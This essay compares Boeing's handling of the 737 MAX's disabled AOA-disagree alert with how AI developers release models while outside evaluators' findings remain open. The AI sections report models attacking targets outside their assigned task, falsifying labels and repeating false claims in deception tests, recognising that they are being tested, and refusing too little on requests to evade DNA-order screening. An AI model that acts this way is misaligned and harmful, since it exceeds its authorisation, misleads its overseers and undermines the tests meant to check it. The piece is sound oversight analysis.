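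Airlines could also pay for an angle-of-attack indicator, a dial that shows the angle itself. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the crash had one. The alert was supposed to work with or without the indicator.

Boeing changed its instructions on this point during development. In January 2014, a review by Boeing and its display supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), produced a requirement to tie the alert to the indicator. In June, Collins noticed that the software requirements did not mention this link and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should not depend on the indicator. The versions Collins delivered in January and April 2015 followed that answer.

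In May 2015, Boeing opened a problem report on a different fault, in which the alert could appear together with a "fail flag". The flag means that one side has no valid sensor reading. Comparing a valid reading with an invalid one is meaningless, so the alert should have stayed off. In July, Collins changed the software so that it checked for the indicator before showing the alert. This fixed the reported problem but also disabled the alert on every aircraft without the indicator. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the reported problem was gone, and closed the report on 29 July.

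The fault therefore came from a correction that had passed through every state up to "closed". In its review, Boeing confirmed that the correction worked, but not that the rest of the alert still worked. A test with two conflicting readings on a display without the indicator would have exposed the new fault. Boeing later blamed its supplier's software. The House committee replied that Boeing had tested that software in 2015 and accepted it.

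### The decision to wait until 2020

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and airlines began flying it in May. Boeing discovered the inoperative alert during routine tests that August and opened a new problem report on the 10th, telling Collins that the alert should not depend on the indicator.

Systems engineers, pilots and crew operations specialists at Boeing reviewed the fault and concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety. They also concluded that the correction could wait for the next display software update, which Boeing planned for 2020 alongside the later MAX 10. In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said its engineers had reached this judgement through the company's standard process.

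A designee, a Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA, also reviewed the fault and agreed to the delay, but the FAA's own engineers did not hear of the decision. Boeing noted the delay in a certification summary dated 8 September 2017 and confirmed it to Collins in November. Boeing later said its senior leaders had not known about the fault until after the crash.

Boeing prepared a Fleet Team Digest, one of its regular notices about problems in service, to tell airlines about the fault, but never sent it. The August problem report had named the digest in response to a prompt about how operators would learn of the fault. On 5 October, an employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred the digest because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and had no crew procedure for an alert that wasn't working. John Hamilton, then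 chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the House committee in October 2019, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that."

Airlines therefore kept relying on Boeing's earlier statements, which had described the alert as standard across the MAX fleet (Los Angeles Times, 2019). On 16 August 2018, a year after finding the fault, Boeing issued a flight crew manual that still showed a working alert for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline that had not bought the indicator. By November, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft, and the alert did not work on about 200 of them.

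### From the crash to the correction

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the FAA about the alert soon afterwards, but accounts differ on when. The House committee puts the briefing before Boeing's bulletin to pilots of 6 November. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) puts it after both the bulletin and the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November. The bulletin and the directive both said that the alert was available only with the optional indicator. A pilot could easily have mistaken this software fault for a normal feature of the option.

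On 6 December, a Boeing safety review board reaffirmed the 2017 judgement that the absence of the alert was not a safety issue. In February 2019, an FAA review board also found that the missing alert "did not represent an unsafe condition".

By then Boeing had decided not to wait until 2020. It gave Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the corrected software 103 days later, on 25 February 2019. The three-year delay therefore seems to have come more from Boeing's update schedule than from the difficulty of the work. Boeing delivered only one aircraft with the new software before the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia. Ethiopian Airlines had also not bought the indicator, so the alert did not work on the crashed aircraft either.

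### Was the alert a safety feature?

In a statement of 29 April 2019, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* (2019), Boeing said the alert was unnecessary for safe operation and denied having deactivated it, intentionally or otherwise. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety investigators, sets out Boeing's reasoning in more detail. Pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and a few other primary indications. Close to a stall, they rely on the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, and on a marker that shows how far they can raise the nose. The procedure for the alert states that airspeed and altitude readings may be wrong, but lists no action to take. On this view, a crew would take the same actions with or without the alert.

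The FAA accepted much of this. In a letter to the committee of 11 July 2019, its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, wrote that the alert was not needed to meet safety regulations. But because Boeing had included the alert in the approved design, every MAX had to have a working alert. Even if Boeing was right about safety, the aircraft it delivered without one did not match their approved design. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted at the October hearing that Boeing had made a mistake in not implementing the alert correctly.

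The House committee did not argue that the alert was safety-critical either. It objected mainly that Boeing had kept quiet about the fault and continued delivering aircraft, and that the FAA knew so little about the company's work. It also quoted Boeing's acknowledgement that the alert would help crews understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure.

Boeing's argument is strongest for a crew that knows the alert is missing. MAX crews' manuals described a working alert, and KNKT notes that pilots trained on earlier 737s would have known of the message. If the alert did not appear, crews had reason to think the sensors agreed. The digest that Boeing never sent could have corrected this belief long before the new software was ready.

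The argument was also first made for the NG, on which a wrong angle-of-attack reading could do less harm. The MAX added MCAS, a flight-control function that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the measured angle is too high. MCAS originally used only one sensor at a time. The alert could not stop MCAS, but learning early that a sensor was wrong mattered more on the MAX than on the NG.

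### The alert's part in the Lion Air crash

The day before the crash, a maintenance engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. That error was more than twice the alert's threshold, so a working alert would have come on during the next flight, to Jakarta. Instead, the crew saw messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a warning light for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. The stick shaker ran throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

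After landing, the captain reported the two messages and the light, but not the stick shaker or the trouble with the stabiliser. An engineer in Jakarta followed the troubleshooting instructions for the altitude message, flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. Those instructions did not include checking the angle-of-attack values, but the instructions for "AOA DISAGREE" did. KNKT concluded that the crew would most likely have reported the alert if it had appeared, and that the check would have revealed the faulty sensor.

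The first part of this reasoning is convincing, because the captain reported exactly the problems that the aircraft had displayed as messages or lights. The second part is less certain, because the Jakarta engineer recorded the procedure for only one of the two "disagree" messages and skipped its required leak test. A third message might not have led to a complete check either. Boeing's 2017 review had also considered maintenance and noted that other messages would still appear if a sensor was stuck or bent, but the Lion Air sensor had a calibration error.

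There is a weaker case that the alert would have saved the crew of flight 610 once they were in the air. The alert would probably have appeared before MCAS activated, since MCAS stayed inactive until the crew retracted the flaps. KNKT found that without it, the pilots lacked valid information and were significantly less aware of their situation. But the alert required no action from them, and their manuals didn't cover MCAS. They were already dealing with the stick shaker, several other warnings and frequent instructions from air traffic control.

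The investigators listed the disabled alert fifth among nine contributing factors, which are in chronological order, not order of importance. The others include Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, the sensor's faulty calibration, the incomplete maintenance log, and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. KNKT defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The investigators' chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that avoiding any one of the nine might have prevented the crash, according to Antara's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*.

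The fault in the alert did not make the aircraft dive. One bad sensor could have activated MCAS even if the alert had worked. The investigators also named no single cause, so summaries that call an open problem report the root cause of the crash are wrong.

### Running the fault through AC 20-189

The FAA did not publish AC 20-189 until 2022, but applying it to this case shows how much of Boeing's decision the current guidance would change. The fault was not strictly an open problem report, because Boeing recorded it five months after certification. The same process should still cover it, since the FAA includes problems found after approval. The guidance also counts the approval of a change to a product as an approval, so a report still open when the FAA approved a later change to the aircraft could become an open problem report at that point.

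The fault was at least Functional, because the alert was a function of the display and did not work. It is harder to decide whether it was Significant. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as Major in normal flight. It reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the control column alone, and that they also had the electric trim and the cutout switches. The alert was not part of this reasoning, so losing it did not change the rating. An engineer who accepted Boeing's assumptions would have classed the fault as Functional.

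An engineer who asked how the crew would discover a bad sensor might have classified the problem as Significant. Without the alert, the crew is more likely to miss a sensor failure, and the failure is more likely to develop into a Major condition. EASA had refused to limit the Significant class to problems that cause a Major condition by themselves. The Lion Air investigation strengthened the case for this classification by showing that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, but much of that evidence came from the crash.

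The table compares the steps in the guidance with what Boeing knew or did in 2017.

| Step in AC 20-189 | The alert in 2017 | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a class | At least Functional | Whether the missing alert could contribute to a Major condition |
| Find the technical cause | The software checked for the indicator first | Little |
| Explain why the safety effect is acceptable | Other instruments, the stick shaker and other maintenance messages remained | Whether these made up for the alert, for maintenance engineers as well as pilots |
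| State any functional limitations | The alert worked only with the optional indicator | Whether crews also needed an instruction |
| Inform affected companies | Boeing told Collins but not the airlines | Whether an airline counts as an affected company |
| Inform the authority | A designee knew; the FAA's own staff did not | Whether a designee's agreement is enough |
| Set a date for the correction | 2020; the guidance sets no deadline | Whether three years was too long |

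Even a Significant classification would not have required Boeing to fix the alert immediately. Boeing could have deferred the fix by showing that the safety effect was acceptable, and the FAA's board accepted a similar argument in 2019. The classification would probably have made it harder to settle the matter without the FAA's engineers, but the guidance does not require their involvement.

The House committee criticised Boeing most for staying silent about the fault, and the guidance is weakest on this point. The FAA's list of stakeholders leaves out operators, so Boeing could have followed the guidance closely and still told the airlines nothing.

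Elwell's letter relied on a firmer rule, that every aircraft must match its approved design, so it matters when Boeing found the fault. If Boeing had found and listed it before March 2017, the FAA could have considered the limitation before approving the aircraft. Once the FAA had approved a design with a working alert, Boeing could not change that design by privately judging the alert unnecessary. It had to restore the alert or, presumably, seek approval for an aircraft without it.

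### The demand for accountability

Boeing changed how it verifies software because of the fault, and KNKT reported that owners of existing MAX aircraft would be able to activate the alert through a service bulletin. The FAA (2022) listed the "AOA DISAGREE" message as "Safety Issue #5" in its summary of the MAX review. That heading appears to conflict with the agency's earlier finding that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition, although a problem can deserve correction without reaching that threshold.

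In September 2020, the House committee reported that it knew of no punitive action by the FAA over the alert and of nobody at Boeing who had been held accountable. It said the faulty Lion Air sensor could have been caught by the repair shop's tests, by the installation check in Denpasar or, most importantly, by a working alert.

On 29 November 2021, three leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure returned to the matter in a letter to the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson. They asked what the agency had done to hold Boeing accountable for knowingly producing aircraft with alerts that did not work, and whether the designee who had agreed to the delay could still act for the FAA. They said they had raised the alert because of lax accountability and oversight, not because they believed it was a safety issue. More than four years after Boeing deferred the correction,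 they still knew of no FAA action against the company over the alert, and they asked for an answer by 13 December.

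## How AI developers handle outside findings that are still open at release

The public learned how Boeing had handled its disabled alert only after a crash and a congressional investigation. AI developers publish much comparable material on the day they release a model, usually in a system card, which describes how they tested the model, what they found and which safeguards they added. System cards also include results from outside evaluators, some of them unfavourable. In the cases below, though, these results are much easier to find than the developer's reasons for releasing the model with the findings unresolved.

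### Who tests the models, and with what access

Governments do some of the outside testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and the United States has a similar body, CAISI. Independent research groups do much of the rest. METR studies how far AI systems can work by themselves, especially on AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio looks for biological misuse. Developers also work with companies such as Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks to test models.

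Evaluators may receive an unfinished version of the model, or one with some safeguards switched off. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Evaluators may have little time. Apollo had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving GPT-6.2 Astra.

The developer summarises the results in its system card, and the evaluator may publish a fuller report later. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after that of GPT-6 Astra. AISI built an imitation company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in for an attacker. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into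 it in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. When METR reported on GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website had needed this kind of legal approval. In September 2026, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix the problems they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay can keep attackers from learning about a weakness while it still works, but it can also keep customers from learning about it.

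### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks outside its task

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is therefore very important that the model stays within its assigned task.

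AISI designed a new test of this after other models attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project.

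AISI then changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%. The drop suggests that users could reduce such attacks simply by spelling out the limits of each task. But they would have to know this, and the system card's section on AISI's tests doesn't include an instruction to do so. AISI designed the exercises to tempt the model, so neither the original rate nor the lower one is an estimate of how often Astra does this in ordinary use.

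Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI looked at a group of runs that were more likely to provoke the behaviour, and in every one of them Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about what was in scope. The model often went out of scope anyway. It tried to get the user's permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI itself raised the main reason to doubt the finding, which is that Astra's chain of thought often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as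 simulated before going out of scope. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI published these results in some detail, including the ones that reflect badly on Astra. But in the section on AISI's tests, it doesn't grade the finding's severity, identify a technical cause or explain why it released the model while AISI was still investigating. None of the seven points in the card's opening safety overview mentions the finding. One of them describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". That may well be true, but the AISI section has no result for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't check the comparison on this test. OpenAI updated the card several times up to 29 September, but the change log has no entry for AISI's follow-up experiments.

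OpenAI added protections that might limit such attacks. It monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. It also tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented the monitoring as a general safeguard and the test results as general evidence. To count the monitoring as a mitigation for AISI's finding, a reader would need to know how often it catches such an attack and whether it does so in time to stop it.

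### Apollo's warning about its own results

Apollo tested a nearly finished version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. In one, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, however, it repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

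The formula for failure-free testing given earlier puts the rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence after 20,000 clean runs, provided that the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Apollo doubted that the conditions would stay the same. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, references to being tested appeared in Astra's chain of thought in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of testing and so little time to test, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

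This counts as an evaluator finding because it identifies a gap in the testing. More tests of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, since the model could recognise those too. Apollo needed more realistic tests or more time, and the system card's account of Apollo's work doesn't mention plans for either.

OpenAI did give a reason for releasing Astra despite one problem it had found itself, which is that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The company remained confident in the release because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. This is a proper justification because it states the problem and gives evidence to set against it. But the evidence is of the kind Apollo had warned about, and six days after the release OpenAI itself added that an absence of observed failures does not establish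 reliability across settings. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may even be a warning sign.

OpenAI also promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways of demonstrating alignment, but it didn't publish the limit with the promise. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days later, did worse again on some of the tests, according to OpenAI's summary as quoted in the newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders could not tell from this whether the new model was close to the limit. Another section of the review is headed "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)", so AISI's concerns about OpenAI's models had not ended with GPT-6 Astra.

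### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, in this case with cyberattacks. OpenAI also said its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards, had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the evaluator, AISI, couldn't confirm the fix because it hadn't been able to test the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

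An aviation authority would still count a fault in this state as open, like the corrected display flicker that was awaiting its review. Transformer, a publication about AI, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly overstated, because outsiders took part in the red-teaming, but they worked in OpenAI's own campaigns, and OpenAI reported their results to the public.

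### GPT-6.2 Astra and a weakness corrected before release

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an evaluator and a developer can resolve a finding before release. With some safeguards off, the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. OpenAI guards against misuse of this knowledge by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate classifiers that block them.

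SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- On 26 October, SecureBio received access to the model.
- On 30 October, it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused 100%.
- On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions. With the classifiers off, the new version refused 100%.
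- On 13 November, SecureBio delivered its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The versions with full safeguards had refused every request in this test from the start. The weakness still mattered, because an attacker might get around the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. The evaluator that found the weakness then tested the fix, which AISI had been unable to do with GPT-5.5.

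The retest used the same benchmark that had exposed the weakness, so the score of 100% alone can't show whether the correction also covers other dangerous requests. Boeing's 2015 retest of its cockpit alert was too narrow in a similar way. SecureBio's assessment partly guarded against this narrowness by also including a broader set of biology questions and manual testing by virologists.

In the table, "not published" means that the account of the test doesn't include the item. The developer may still have done the work.

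| | GPT-6 Astra, tested by AISI | GPT-6 Astra, tested by Apollo | GPT-6.2 Astra, tested by SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Attacks outside the assigned task | Low rates of deception are weak evidence, because the model so often mentions being tested | The model itself rarely refused requests about evading DNA checks |
| Version tested | Not published | Nearly final | Early version, then launch candidates |
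| Conditions | Simulated exercises, with no real network | Six environments over three days | With and without safeguards |
| Severity | Not published | Not published | No grade, but SecureBio's "most consequential" finding |
| Cause | Not published | Awareness of testing and limited time | Not published |
| Mitigation | Clearer instructions reduced the attacks from 12% to 0.4% | Not published | Updated model, with classifiers as a second layer |
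| Reason for releasing with the finding open | Not published | Not published | Does not apply, because OpenAI fixed it first |
| Follow-up | Experiments under way at release | Not published | Retest before release, with 100% refusals |

### What Anthropic and Google report

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the evaluator Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of the model, internally or externally, because it deceived so readily in Apollo's tests. Anthropic explained that this version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions. It largely corrected the problem with further training and released a later version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, described the card's 30-page alignment assessment as the industry's first comprehensive one.

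Apollo's advice was unusually useful to readers because it addressed whether to release the model. Apollo's part of the GPT-6 Astra card, by contrast, contains results and a warning about how to interpret them, but no recommendation for or against release. A developer can publish all of an evaluator's results without revealing whether the evaluator would have released the model.

Anthropic's more recent summaries describe outside testing that supported its own conclusions. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. It used nearly the same words about METR in the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

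Anthropic itself raised the unresolved questions in these summaries. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the card for the 5.1 models, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released the models with both uncertainties on record. Anthropic has also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, giving it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It attributed that decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, not to an evaluator's finding.

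Outsiders have to guess more about Google's approach. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which gives it a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, so nobody can ask them whether they agree with Google's account or whether the company fixed what they found. He suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. This would take the developer very little effort, and it would have been especially helpful with GPT-5.5.

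### OpenAI's safety cases and staged safeguards

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

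On 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described its safeguards more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by the company's staff and public release. During research, OpenAI isolates models from outside systems. For staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and at public release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The GPT-6 Astra card also describes alignment tests that could block a model from wider use by staff.

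OpenAI could use a safety case for each release to record why an outside finding may stay open. But none of the section headings in the November account refers to outside evaluators, and the September guidelines are about training rather than release. OpenAI describes its outside assessors in a separate announcement.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In the passage describing this process, outside experts inform the company's work but have no vote on the release.

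### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work partly inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and how long assessors must wait before publishing.

In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot offers less, according to several researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's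 assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

These limits matter for open findings because the missing items in the table are mostly things employees know. An outside tester can measure how often a model attacks the wrong target, but may need the people who trained it to explain why, or to say what the company discussed before deciding to release it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

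## Which parts of the aviation practice fit AI models

To adopt aviation's practice, an AI developer would have to record each finding, count the mitigations, classify the finding, look for its cause, check how it combines with others, tell the people affected, and submit the decision to someone who can refuse it. Aviation developed these steps for programs that people write line by line. Manufacturers now also want to install components that learn from data, so aviation has had to consider what counts as a fault in a machine-learning model and whether an aircraft may fly with a model that has known errors.

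### How aviation treats errors in its own machine-learning components

In a concept paper published in March 2024, EASA describes how an applicant might turn a model's error rate into a probability of failure. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the weather and light for a camera that recognises runways, then lists the ways the component can fail and measures how often each occurs. Models usually do worse on new data than on the data they learned from, so the applicant adds a margin. If the component misses the runway in 1% of training images, and engineers estimate that the rate could be half a percentage point higher on new images, the safety assessment starts from 1.5%.

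The applicant also looks for conditions in which the errors cluster. If most of the misses occur in snow, for example, the applicant can restrict the component to other weather. EASA warns that the error figures are averages and acknowledges that they are hard to relate to the probabilities in a safety assessment.

The American engineering standards body SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their presentation on its seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats a deployed model as software that can qualify "with or without Open Problem Reports" and describes safety in machine learning as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under this approach, a component allowed to miss up to 2% of runways meets its requirement if it misses 1.5%, so one missed runway is not necessarily a fault. A problem report becomes necessary if the rate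 rises above 2%, or if the misses cluster somewhere dangerous.

Aviation accepts such errors only within narrow limits. EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components that contain Level A or B items, and the draft standard also stops at Level C. Both therefore keep machine learning out of functions whose failure could be Hazardous or Catastrophic. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation.

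| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act | Published on 10 November 2025 for consultation |
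| ARP6983/ED-324 | Supervised, non-adaptive machine learning up to Level C | Still a draft |

The committee had hoped to publish the joint standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in June 2027. The 2025 proposal is only a first step. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss.

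### Published arguments for and against the transfer

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) supports borrowing from aviation because aviation sets a numerical risk limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour for critical functions such as flight control, while AI regulation lacks verifiable thresholds. The paper argues that the aviation standard proves such thresholds are possible for complex systems. This gives DO-178C too much credit, because the limit applies to failure conditions and nobody can confirm by testing that software meets it. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for setting a threshold but a poor one for measuring whether complex software meets it.

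*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's documentation and third-party validation as a model for AI transparency. It also notes that AI, unlike aviation, may gain unforeseen capabilities, pose risks during development, and be applied in unpredictable ways. An open problem report can help with these differences only after someone has noticed the problem.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) makes the most detailed argument. Zietsman accepts that DO-178C's requirements don't work for AI systems, because engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to written requirements as they can with ordinary code. But he argues that DO-178C's requirements still work for the documents that govern a system, such as the standing instructions a company gives a model. A document doesn't change between readings, so a reviewer can check whether each claim has evidence and whether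 the document states when it expires.

Even perfect instructions don't make a model follow them, so checking documents can't replace testing. Zietsman's argument applies better to open problem reports, because the decision to leave a problem open is recorded in a document whose claim, evidence and assumptions a reviewer can check.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on aviation systems, cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each met only some of the objectives.

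### An invented finding

The finding in this example, and all its figures, are invented.

An outside evaluator asks a chat model for help sabotaging the safety controls of a chemical plant. In 1,000 trials with varied wording, the model gives usable help 20 times (2%). The developer adds a filter, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones before the user sees them. The evaluator runs 300 more trials with the filter on and gets no harmful answers. The developer wants to release the model the following week, in its own app and to other companies that build products on it. Some of those companies can switch the filter off.

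### Recording a fault without a complete specification

An aviation engineer can usually compare what the software did with a requirement, but no document gives the right answer to everything a person might type into a chat model. EASA told the September conference that behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements, even for the narrower components that aviation is considering.

However, to record a fault, a developer needs only one relevant rule, such as "the model must not help anyone disable a plant's safety controls". Aviation's definition of a problem report also covers anomalous behaviour in general.

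The missing specification is a bigger problem when the developer wants to know what it has overlooked. An aviation team can check its list of requirements for any it hasn't tested, but an AI developer has no list of requirements that covers everything its model can do. EASA's answer for aviation is that an applicant who buys a ready-made model for one function should deactivate the functions it doesn't use. The seller of a general assistant can't do this, because customers pay for its wide range of functions.

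Randomness is easier to handle. Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so a second team may not get a harmful answer from the same question. But the team can reproduce the rate of harmful answers if the record includes the model version, the settings, the prompts, the number of trials and the rule for judging an answer harmful. Twenty harmful answers in 1,000 trials are consistent with a true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%. A second evaluator who gets 1.5% under the same conditions has confirmed the finding, and one who gets 0.1% in a test of the same size has reason to check for a difference in the set-up.

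### What 300 clean trials show about the filter

The formula for failure-free testing in the section on justifications also works for separate trials. If the true rate of harmful answers with the filter on is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is therefore:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

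This is just under 1%. The filter almost certainly has some effect, because at the original rate of 2% the chance of 300 clean trials would be only about 0.2%. But the result supports the claim that the filter has roughly halved the rate, not that it has eliminated harmful answers. Without the filter, 300 trials would have produced about six harmful answers, so the test included only about six cases where the filter mattered.

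A rate of 1% can be very high when someone is trying to cause the failure. A power interruption on an aircraft occurs at some natural frequency, while an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The developer can get much better evidence by testing the filter directly. If it collects 300 harmful answers and the filter blocks them all, the filter misses less than about 1% of such answers. The combined rate is then roughly 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. Collecting those answers from the normal model would take about 15,000 trials, but a version with its safeguards off could produce them much faster.

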